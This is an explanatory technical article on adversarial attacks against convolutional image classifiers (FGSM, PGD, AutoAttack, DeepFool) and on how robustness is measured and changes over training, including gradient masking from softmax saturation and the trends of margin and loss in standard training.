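# Adversarial vulnerability during the training of convolutional image classifiers, and whether early measurements predict final robustness

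## What is adversarial vulnerability in an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Adversarial vulnerability is its tendency to give a wrong label when someone alters the picture very slightly in a way chosen to cause the error. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and to a person it usually looks the same as the original. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives an early demonstration with GoogLeNet, a large image classifier. Shifting a photograph's pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record changed the label GoogLeNet gave it.

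An attack can remove nearly all of a classifier's accuracy. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on handwritten digits. The network correctly labelled 99.2% of unaltered test images, a measure called clean accuracy. A one-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy to 6.4%.

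*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier et al., 2019) defines vulnerability as the probability that some change within a given size limit alters the predicted class. This includes changes from one wrong label to another. Most experiments instead report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still labels correctly under a specified attack and size limit. Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy. An attack can miss a harmful change that exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., *RobustBench*, 2020).

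### The network and its training

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds the products, so the same filter can respond to an edge anywhere in the image. A simple function then replaces negative sums with zero, and pooling layers shrink the result by keeping the largest value in each small patch. The digit network of Mądry and colleagues has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, a pooling layer after each, and then a layer of 1,024 units, each of which receives every value from the previous layer. Experiments on colour photographs mostly use ResNets, which are much deeper and have shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, and WideResNets, which have more filters per layer.

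The last layer gives one number per class, the logit, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. To train the network, one also needs a measure of how wrong it is. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class $y$:

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

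With three classes and logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the first class has a probability of 0.66. The loss is 0.42 if the first class is correct and 1.42 if the second is.

Each training step computes the average loss on a small batch of images, calculates how that loss changes with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, and the learning rate sets the size of the move. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. With 50,000 images in batches of 128, an epoch takes 391 steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, which lets researchers later attack the network as it was at that point.

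The learning rate usually changes during training. A schedule may lower it smoothly or cut it abruptly at chosen epochs, as Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) did at epochs 100 and 150 in the reference run of *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Abrupt cuts matter when reading any curve over epochs because they can cause sudden jumps. Mądry and colleagues saw the training loss on attacked images drop sharply at each cut on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

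### The size of a perturbation

A perturbation $\delta$ is the difference between the altered image and the original. The perturbation size ε is the maximum length allowed for $\delta$, and it is meaningful only with a specified norm, the rule for measuring length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

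In an 8-bit image, each pixel value is a whole number from 0 to 255, and a colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue. Software usually divides these values by 255, so a limit of ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm lets every value in the image change at the same time by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. For example, a value of 120 could end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

An ℓ2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change to an image, so an attacker can change every value slightly or concentrate most of the change in a few pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, or 3,072 values. Moving all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. The usual ℓ2 limit on this dataset is 0.5, which allows a change of only about 2.3/255 per value if spread evenly. ℓ2 limits therefore need to grow with the image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues scale them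 by the square root of the number of values to keep the change per pixel constant.

The common limits are conventions. Croce and colleagues adopted 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet from earlier work, reasoning that the true label should not change within them. This is a weaker condition than requiring the changes to be invisible. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reported that even simple algorithms detect images attacked at 8/255 almost perfectly. That limit is still the usual one for comparing networks, and it is suitable for that purpose whether or not a real attacker would choose it.

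### How an attack works

The attacks below, with one exception inside AutoAttack, assume that the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute the input gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel changes. For a very small perturbation, the rise in loss is roughly the sum over all pixels of gradient times change. If every change must lie between −ε and ε, the largest possible sum comes from moving each pixel by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

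$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for the image and y for its correct label. Random noise of the same size does far less damage, because its effects on the loss mostly cancel, whereas those of FGSM all add up. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" shows that for a single linear unit with n inputs and an average weight size of m, the attack shifts the output by εmn, so with thousands of pixels a tiny ε can produce a large shift.

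FGSM treats the loss as a straight slope across the whole allowed region. Where the slope bends, one long step can miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes several shorter steps of size α and recomputes the gradient before each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\right)$$

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any image outside the limit to the nearest point within it. For the ℓ∞ norm, this means clipping each pixel's total change to the range from −ε to ε. The attack must also keep pixel values in the valid range of 0 to 255, which it does by clipping them, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes.

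In a two-pixel example, the original image has levels 120 and 60, with ε = 8 levels and α = 2. The attack often begins from a random point within the limit, here (121, 61). If the gradient is positive for the first pixel and negative for the second for three steps, the image moves to (127, 55). If the gradient there is (0.3, 0.05), both signs are now positive, so the next step leads to (129, 57). The first pixel is now 9 levels from its original value, which exceeds the limit of 8, so projection moves it back to 128. The second is only 3 levels from its original value, so the step ends at (128, 57). FGSM, starting from the original image with a positive sign for the first pixel and a negative sign for the second, would have moved straight to (128, 52), without adjusting for the second pixel's later change of sign.

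A number after the name is usually the step count, so PGD-20 takes twenty steps. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks. When they attacked it at 8/255, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the attack is reported with it.

PGD can still fail because of a badly chosen step size or gradient masking, in which uninformative gradients make a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020) addressed both problems with AutoAttack, presented in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines four attacks whose settings are fixed in advance. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the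 label, and the fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published networks without random components and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 networks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of the RobustBench ranking.

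DeepFool estimates how far an image is from the decision boundary, whereas PGD searches for a misclassified image within a fixed distance. Every classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one or more for each label, and the decision boundary is where two labels tie for the highest score. The margin of an image is its distance to the nearest point on that boundary. For a linear classifier with two classes and output $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the ℓ2 margin is exactly $|f(x)| / \|w\|_2$. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) extends this to deep networks by replacing the network with a linear approximation at the current image, moving to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeating until the label changes. On two CIFAR-10 networks, the average perturbation had an ℓ2 length of only 2.3% and 3.0% of the image's own length. The method is greedy and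 may not find the shortest perturbation, so it can overestimate the margin but not underestimate it. DeepFool also has an ℓ∞ version.

### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training uses unaltered images only. It seeks weights θ that make the average loss on them small:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; L(\theta, x, y)$$

Nothing in this objective rewards the network for giving the same label to a slightly altered image. Adversarial training puts the attacker into the objective. In the form that Mądry and colleagues established, it seeks weights that make the average loss small after the worst allowed change to each image:

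$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. At each step, the procedure runs PGD against the current network on a batch of images, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked batch. It runs a new attack at every step because an image that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones. Danskin's theorem justifies updating the weights this way if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly in a convolutional network, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in their experiments.

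Adversarial training requires more computation than standard training and lowers accuracy on clean images. A seven-step attack adds seven forward and backward passes through the network to every training step. Mądry and colleagues reported 95.2% clean accuracy for a widened ResNet on CIFAR-10 after standard training, against 87.3% for the adversarially trained network in their main results. Later defences have reduced this loss without removing it. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks with standard ones of the same or a related architecture and found that the robust networks' clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on average. The most robust network in his comparison, a very large WideResNet, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Ordinary research models have much lower robust accuracy. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and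 Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95% for a PreActResNet-18, a ResNet of moderate size, after training on ten-step PGD attacks.

### The datasets

Six collections of labelled images supply nearly all the evidence on how robustness changes during training.

- MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels each, of which 60,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing.
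- Fashion-MNIST copies that format and split with photographs of clothing in ten categories, as a harder substitute.
- SVHN contains colour photographs of house-number digits taken from street views, at 32 × 32 pixels.
- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of the same size in ten classes of animals and vehicles, 50,000 of them for training.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images in 100 classes, so each class has a tenth as many examples.
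- ImageNet, in its usual version, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, at much higher resolution.

Results on one dataset may not hold on another. MNIST images are almost black and white, and experimenters commonly allow each pixel to change by up to 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

### The course of training and its end

Most published robustness figures describe a finished network or the best checkpoint of a run. Clean accuracy is a poor guide to how robustness changed during training. In one of their adversarial training runs on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that error on unaltered validation images had levelled off while error on attacked ones was still changing, and they used the latter to decide when to stop. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues wrote in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that they knew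 of no earlier study that had followed the margin through training.

Tracking robustness during training raises two questions. The first is how robustness changes from epoch to epoch, and how this depends on the training method, the dataset and the attack. The second is whether an early measurement predicts final robustness, which can remain uncertain even when the general shape of the curve is known. Suppose network A has 40% robust accuracy at epoch 10 and network B has 30%. If both then lose ten points, A stays ahead, as the early measurement predicted. If A loses 25 points and B loses five, both curves still fall, but B finishes ahead. One run is enough to draw the curve for its own settings, but testing prediction requires many networks, each measured both early and late.

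## How is robustness measured at each stage of training?

For the same network and attack, the curve over training can rise or fall depending on which quantity is plotted. The usual measures are robust accuracy, the drop from clean to robust accuracy, the share of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly under attack, the rise in loss, and the average margin.

### Accuracy, drop and survival

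Alongside vulnerability, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues in 2019 defined adversarial damage, the average increase in a chosen loss after an attack. For a classifier φ, an image x with label y and a perturbation δ, the two are:

$$\text{vulnerability} = P_x\big(\exists\, \delta : \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \ \text{and}\ \varphi(x+\delta) \neq \varphi(x)\big)$$

$$\text{damage} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(x+\delta, y) - L(x, y)\big]$$

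If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, damage equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. Damage cannot exceed vulnerability, which also counts changes from one wrong label to another. The two are equal for a network that makes no mistakes on clean images.

The measures can disagree widely. For example, suppose a network's clean accuracy rises from 50% at epoch 1 to 94% at epoch 50, while its robust accuracy rises from 20% to 25%.

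| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 50% | 94% |
| Robust accuracy | 20% | 25% |
| Drop after the attack | 30 points | 69 points |
| Correctly labelled images that survive | 40% | 27% |

Robust accuracy (second row) has risen by five points, so the network now labels more attacked images correctly. But attacks on correctly labelled images now succeed 73% of the time, up from 60% (fourth row), so the network's correct answers have become more fragile.

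The fall from 40% to 27% could happen without any image becoming easier to attack. For example, a network might label 50 of 100 test images correctly at epoch 1, with 20 of those surviving the attack. At epoch 50, the same 50 images could still be correct and the same 20 still survive, while the network has also learned 44 harder images, of which 5 survive. The share is then 25 out of 94, or 27%. A researcher can separate changes in robustness from changes in which images are counted by following a fixed group of images that the network labels correctly at every checkpoint.

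A different weakness of the drop is that it cannot be larger than clean accuracy, so the network in the example could not have lost more than 50 points at epoch 1 however fragile it was. At the start of training, a network may give every image the same label. On CIFAR-10 it then has 10% clean accuracy, 10% robust accuracy, no drop, a survival share of 100% and zero vulnerability. This useless network is perfectly robust by every one of these measures except robust accuracy, so a curve of drop or survival share that begins there will almost always show robustness declining. Plotting clean and robust accuracy together is the safest choice, since a reader can work out the drop and the survival share from them.

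### The rise in loss and the average margin

The loss can rise under attack even when no predicted label changes, so it shows small differences that accuracy does not. However, it also depends on the scale of the logits. With two classes, if the correct logit leads by 2 before the attack and trails by 1 after it, the cross-entropy loss goes from 0.13 to 1.31, a rise of about 1.2. If all the logits are ten times larger, the predicted labels are the same, but the lead goes from 20 to −10 and the loss rises by about 10.

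Logits tend to grow during training, so a rising curve of loss damage may partly reflect their larger scale. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 × 256 pixels. Test error fell throughout training, but test cross-entropy began to rise at around epoch 40. They also compared the last 20 epochs with the 20 epochs of lowest test loss. A given rise in loss corresponded to a different fall in accuracy in each group, so a loss curve cannot replace an accuracy curve. The fall in accuracy stayed almost exactly proportional to vulnerability in both groups.

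The size of the input gradient gives an estimate that takes less computation. For a small ε, an ℓ∞ attack raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which can be computed in a single backward pass. In the same experiments, this quantity tracked the increase in loss well throughout training, but the estimate was too low because gradients at the clean images were on average half as large as those nearby.

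The average margin has the advantage of not requiring a choice of ε. Robust accuracy at a given ε is the share of images that the network labels correctly and whose margin is larger than ε, so it can be calculated at every ε from the full set of margins, but not from the average alone. If ten images all have a margin of 2/255, robust accuracy at ε = 1/255 is 100%. If five of the margins later shrink to 0.5/255 and the other five grow to 7.5/255, the average doubles to 4/255 while robust accuracy at 1/255 falls to 50%. The median or several percentiles are more informative because a few very large margins can keep the average high even when many images have small ones. A study should also state whether it leaves out misclassified images, because doing so changes which images are measured from one checkpoint to the next, as in the survival example.

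### A fresh attack at a useful size

Each checkpoint needs a fresh attack, as each step of adversarial training does, because the worst perturbation changes with the weights. If a researcher builds attacked images against the network at epoch 1 and reuses them at epoch 50, the researcher measures how well old attacks carry over to new weights. High accuracy on those images may mean only that the decision boundary has moved. The attack has to start again from the clean images at each checkpoint, with the same test images, ε, number of steps and step size.

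Measuring robustness at every epoch takes a lot of computation with strong attacks. The 2020 version of AutoAttack (Croce and Hein) runs 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, then PGD and FAB against nine target classes each, with 100 steps per class, and finally up to 5,000 queries of Square Attack. This adds up to as many as 1,900 gradient steps per image, compared with 20 for PGD-20. One practical option is to run PGD at every epoch and AutoAttack at a few checkpoints, including the first, the last and any where the PGD curve changes direction.

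An attack that needs little compute can show how vulnerability changes with another quantity, even if it overestimates robustness. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested ten trained networks with one-step attacks, multi-step attacks and DeepFool. Measured vulnerability varied considerably between attacks, but for each attack it rose almost linearly with the average size of the input gradient. This finding is limited to ordinary networks with usable gradients, so it does not extend to networks with gradient masking.

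The choice of ε can also make a curve uninformative. Suppose that nearly all of a network's margins are about 1/255 at epoch 10 and about 2/255 at epoch 50. An attack at 8/255 succeeds on almost every image at both epochs, so the curve stays near zero even though the margins have doubled. An attack at 0.1/255 fails on almost every image, so robust accuracy nearly equals clean accuracy at both epochs. The curve shows the change in margins only if ε lies between the two values, for example at 1.5/255.

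Experiments on standard training often need a much smaller ε than the 8/255 used to compare adversarially trained networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used 0.5% of the pixel range (about 1.3/255) when comparing training methods, and 0.08% (about 0.2/255) when comparing image sizes. Plotting three or four values of ε together makes it easy to see whether a flat curve is due to the network or to the choice of attack.

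### How growing confidence can hide vulnerability

PGD needs a usable gradient, and a very confident network may not supply one. The reason follows from the cross-entropy loss, $L = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The first term has a derivative of −1 with respect to the correct logit and 0 with respect to the others. The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_k$ is $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is the softmax probability $p_k$. Together:

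$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \begin{cases} p_y - 1 & \text{if } k = y \\ p_k & \text{if } k \neq y \end{cases}$$

For the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, with the first class correct, the three values are −0.34, 0.24 and 0.10. They sum to zero, as they always do in exact arithmetic. The chain rule then gives the input gradient, and since $1 - p_y$ is the sum of the other probabilities, it simplifies to:

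$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \left(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

Every term in the gradient contains the probability of a wrong class. As the network becomes more confident in the correct class, these probabilities shrink towards zero and the gradient shrinks with them.

In exact arithmetic, this would not hinder an ℓ∞ attack, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. Computers, however, store numbers with limited precision, usually 32 bits. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, work out the consequences in terms of the logit gap:

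$$m = z_y - \log \sum_{j \neq y} e^{z_j}, \qquad p_y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

The gap $m$ measures how far the correct logit exceeds the others combined, whereas the margin is a distance between images. Software computes $p_y$ by adding $e^{-m}$ to 1. Adding less than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 has no effect in 32-bit arithmetic, and $e^{-m}$ falls below that when the gap passes 16.6. The sum and $p_y$ are then exactly 1, so the loss and the gradient for the correct logit are exactly 0. The wrong classes' gradients don't involve this addition, and they remain nonzero because 32-bit numbers near zero can be far smaller than the spacing between those near 1.

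| Logit gap | Exact size of the correct class's gradient | Its 32-bit value | Wrong classes' 32-bit gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | accurate | accurate |
| 18 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | accurate |
| 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0 | 0 |

Barron and colleagues give the example of logits 9, −9 and −9, where the gap is 17.3. For these logits, the standard functions in the machine-learning library JAX return zero for both the loss and the correct class's gradient. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) named this failure Softmax Collapse.

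Past a gap of about 17, PGD still moves the image, but its calculation lacks the term $-\nabla_x z_y$. It raises the wrong classes' logits without accounting for the correct one, so it may choose a direction that raises a wrong logit by 1 and the correct logit by 3, which takes the image further from an error. The wrong classes' gradients also become zero at a gap of about 88, where they fall below the normal range of 32-bit floating-point numbers, or at about 103 on hardware that supports smaller, subnormal numbers. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack then stops and the image counts as robust. Pixel gradients can vanish earlier, because the backward pass multiplies these tiny values by other small numbers at each layer.

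Measured robust accuracy can therefore change even when the classifier's decisions do not. In 2020 Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031, close to 8/255, on a published CIFAR-10 network. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant, which leaves every predicted label the same, restored the gradients and produced a much lower robust accuracy. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) likewise reports clear changes in accuracy under PGD when one model's logits are multiplied by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, 2025) also traces overestimated robustness to rounding and to underflow, in which numbers too small to store are lost. It proposes a loss function with a scaling factor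 chosen to reduce these errors.

The problem can worsen as training goes on, which could distort a curve over epochs. Once a network labels a training image correctly, multiplying its logits by any number above 1 lowers the loss further, so training keeps widening the gap between them. Barron and colleagues observed this in small networks trained on modular arithmetic. The gap levelled off at about 18 with weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, and kept rising without it. Their networks were not image classifiers, and how quickly a convolutional network reaches such gaps depends on its training. But the arithmetic is the same for any network that uses the standard functions, and masking would produce the kind of late rise in robust accuracy under PGD that the delayed-robustness experiments report.

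### Checks for masking

The most direct check is to record the share of zero entries in the input gradient at each checkpoint. If this share and robust accuracy grow together over training, the rise in robust accuracy is suspect. A researcher can then divide the logits by 10 or 100 before the attack and see whether robust accuracy falls. Computing the loss in 64-bit arithmetic raises the first threshold from a gap of 16.6 to 36.7. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in fast training, lowers it to about 5.5, a gap that corresponds to only 99.6% confidence.

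Another remedy is to attack a loss that does not flatten out. The CW loss, named after Carlini and Wagner, is the best wrong logit minus the correct one:

$$\text{CW} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

It is often called a margin loss, although it compares logits and does not measure a distance in the input. Its gradient is +1 for the best wrong logit and −1 for the correct one, whatever the gap. Extreme rescaling could still cause trouble, so Croce and Hein divided the difference by another difference between logits to obtain the DLR loss:

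$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 20, 2 and −1 and the first class is correct, CW is −18 and DLR is −18/21, or about −0.86. Multiplying the logits by ten changes CW to −180 but does not change DLR.

The attack's loss function affects measured robustness. Croce and Hein compared attacks on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Their best fixed-step version of PGD gave an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with CW and 50.47% with DLR. Adjusting the step size automatically lowered these averages to 54.00%, 49.46% and 48.53%, which were smaller reductions than those from replacing cross-entropy with CW or DLR.

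AutoAttack covers several causes of attack failure at once. It includes the gradient-free Square Attack, a PGD attack with a version of the DLR loss, and FAB. FAB uses differences between logits, and *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that rescaling the logits does not affect its output. FAB also minimises the perturbation, which makes it suitable for tracking margins through training.

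Increasing the number of steps can show whether an attack stopped too early, but it doesn't help when the gradient is zero. Even where gradients are usable, Croce and Hein found that the loss levels off after a few steps of ordinary PGD, and they warn against judging an attack's strength by its step count. Varying the step size and the random starting point also helps.

Researchers can check an attack by raising ε until the highest possible robust accuracy is known. At ε = 128/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network must give all of these grey images the same label, which is correct for only 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set because its ten classes are equally common. If measured robust accuracy stays above 10% at this ε, the attack is missing changes that would fool the network. Passing this test does not guarantee that the attack works well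 at 8/255.

### Sampling error and differences between runs

A robust accuracy measured on n test images has a standard error of:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where p is the true robust accuracy. At 50%, the 95% interval is about ±3.1 points with 1,000 images and ±1.0 point with 10,000. At 25%, it is ±2.7 and ±0.8 points. The survival share is less certain because it uses only correctly labelled images. In the example at the start of this section, 1,000 test images would leave 500 to count at epoch 1, and the share of 40% would carry an interval of ±4.3 points.

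Testing the same images at every checkpoint makes changes in robustness easier to detect. Suppose that between two checkpoints, 60 images out of 1,000 become robust and 40 stop being robust. Robust accuracy rises by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1 point. If each checkpoint had its own random set of 1,000 images and a robust accuracy near 25%, the standard error of the difference would be almost twice as large.

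Testing on more images gives a more precise figure for one trained network, but it doesn't measure how much that figure would vary between training runs. A number called the seed sets the network's random starting weights and the random order of the training images. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, trained each of their image classifiers with 100 different seeds. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of clean accuracy was 0.22 points for ResNet20, 0.61 for ResNet56 and 0.17 for ResNet110, with no consistent trend by depth. They use "robustness" to mean a small spread across seeds and ran no attacks, so their results are not evidence of resistance to adversarial examples.

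Across the 100 runs of ResNet20, the gap in clean accuracy between the best and worst runs was 11.04 points after 10 epochs, 2.18 after 50 and 1.18 after 200. These experiments did not test whether robust accuracy follows the same pattern. If it does, a single early measurement is less informative about a training method than a single late one. A difference of a few points between two methods at epoch 10 could then be due entirely to their seeds, so comparing them would require several runs of each.

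Robust error can also differ between neighbouring checkpoints of one run. In 2020, Rice and colleagues reported final robust error as an average over the last five epochs. It was 51.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a spread of ±0.41 points, and 85.5% on ImageNet at 4/255, with a spread of ±8.87 points. When the spread is as large as it was on ImageNet, the last checkpoint alone gives a poor estimate of final robust error.

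### Choosing a checkpoint

Many studies report the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on the test set. The highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high by chance. If 50 checkpoints all had a true robust accuracy of 50% and their measurement errors were independent, the highest measured accuracy would be about 1.1 percentage points too high on average with 10,000 test images, and about 3.6 points too high with 1,000. The actual bias is usually smaller, because checkpoints from one run tend to succeed and fail on the same images.

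Choosing the checkpoint on images kept out of the final test avoids biasing the result. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images for this purpose. The checkpoint they selected had a robust test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the one that did best on the test set itself. Selecting on test data lowered the measured error of this network, a PreActResNet-18, by at most 0.2 points, but one run is not enough to estimate the bias in other settings.

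Choosing the best checkpoint matters more when robust error fluctuates between epochs. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images with machine-generated labels to the training set and measured a robust error of 40.2% at the best checkpoint, compared with an average of 47.1% (±4.32 points) over the last five epochs. They attribute most of this difference to fluctuation between epochs. These fluctuations are too large to be sampling error on 10,000 test images, so some checkpoints really were more robust than others. A study that reports only the best checkpoint therefore describes a network that existed only briefly during training.

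Forecasts need the same caution. A researcher who compares measurements from epochs 5, 10 and 20 with final robustness, and reports only the epoch that predicted it best, has used the final results to choose the predictor. The researcher has to fix the epoch in advance, or choose it on one set of networks and test it on another.

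## How does robustness change when training uses only clean images?

As standard training proceeds, the network labels more images correctly, but images end up closer to the decision boundary than they were early in training. Robust accuracy under a very small attack rises at first, because the network is still learning to tell the classes apart, and can later fall while clean accuracy is still improving. Under an attack of size 8/255, robust accuracy is close to zero by the end of training. Only a few published experiments track these quantities from epoch to epoch, and those experiments differ in network, dataset and measure.

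### The distance to the decision boundary

In 2020, Mickisch and colleagues trained a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST for 40 epochs with the cross-entropy loss. Before training and after every epoch, they used DeepFool to estimate the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ margins of 1,000 random training images and 1,000 random test images. They averaged each type of margin over each set, including misclassified images.

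The average margin was very small with the random starting weights and rose to its highest point after the first epoch. It then dropped sharply over the next few epochs and more slowly until epoch 40. The pattern was the same under both norms, and training and test images had similar margins. Test error also fell during much of this decline, and the margins kept shrinking after the error had almost stopped changing. The decline continued when the team trained for longer.

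The small margins at the start say little about a useful classifier, because they mostly describe how easily one wrong label turns into another.

For MNIST, Mickisch and colleagues used a dense network, in which every unit receives all the values from the previous layer, so this result doesn't show how convolutional networks behave. Training and test error quickly fell to almost zero, but the average ℓ2 margin still declined slightly after the first epoch. They mention the same trend on CIFAR-10 in their abstract, but postponed those results and a description of their networks to a later version of the paper. Their evidence for convolutional networks therefore comes from Fashion-MNIST.

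Like the survival share, the average margin of correctly classified images can fall without any image becoming easier to attack. Misclassified images had much smaller margins than correctly classified ones, and an image that the network has just learned to label correctly has only just crossed the boundary, so adding it to the correct group can lower the average. Mickisch and colleagues considered this effect, plotted the full distribution of margins at epochs 10, 20 and 40, and concluded that newly corrected images account for only part of the decline. The average over all images supports this conclusion because it includes both correct and incorrect images at every epoch. Misclassified images do lower that average as the boundary approaches them, but they are a minority and their margins are already small, so they cannot lower it by much.

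Errors in DeepFool are another possible cause, since it can overestimate the margin and the size of the overestimate may change during training. Mickisch and colleagues describe the method as working on the class probabilities and not on the logits. This matters for a confident network. With two classes and logits that change linearly with the image, the length of DeepFool's first step is

$$\frac{\sinh(m)}{m} \times \text{the true margin}$$

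where $m$ is the logit gap. The step is 1.2 times too long at a gap of 1 and about 15 times too long at a gap of 5. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so the excess stays in the estimate. If their code followed the description, growing confidence would have made the margins appear to grow. The measured margins shrank, so this error cannot explain the decline and may have hidden some of it.

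The results were partly different for a larger network, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) tracked the average distance between test images and the network's decision boundary. The distance was already small at the start, fell rapidly during the first few epochs, and then fluctuated for many epochs without falling further. The main text doesn't give the number of epochs or explain how the distance was measured, so the result is hard to compare with others.

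Both experiments showed a fast early decline, but only the one on Fashion-MNIST showed the jump after the first epoch and the slow decline later. The experiments used different networks and datasets, so it is impossible to tell which caused the differences. Shamir and colleagues interpret their curve as evidence of two phases, in which the boundary first moves close to the natural images and then bends around individual images to fit their labels.

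### Vulnerability and the test loss

In 2019, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tracked the loss, the input gradient and how often an attack changed the predicted label throughout training. They used CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 × 256 pixels and a network with eight convolutional layers of 64 filters each. Test cross-entropy began to rise around epoch 40, while test error was still falling. The attack was PGD from a random starting point, with a limit of 0.08% of the pixel range, or about 0.2/255.

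Robust error followed the cross-entropy rather than the clean error. It fell while the network was learning the classes, then rose with the cross-entropy. Vulnerability, the rise in loss under attack and the size of the input gradient also followed the cross-entropy closely. The late rise in robust error occurred in networks with little or no adversarial training.

The turning point is approximate, given as epoch 40 in the main text and epoch 50 in a figure caption. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues smoothed these curves by giving the previous plotted point a weight of 0.9 and the new measurement a weight of 0.1. With one measurement per epoch, the data behind each plotted point are about nine epochs old on average, so the true turn probably came somewhat earlier than plotted.

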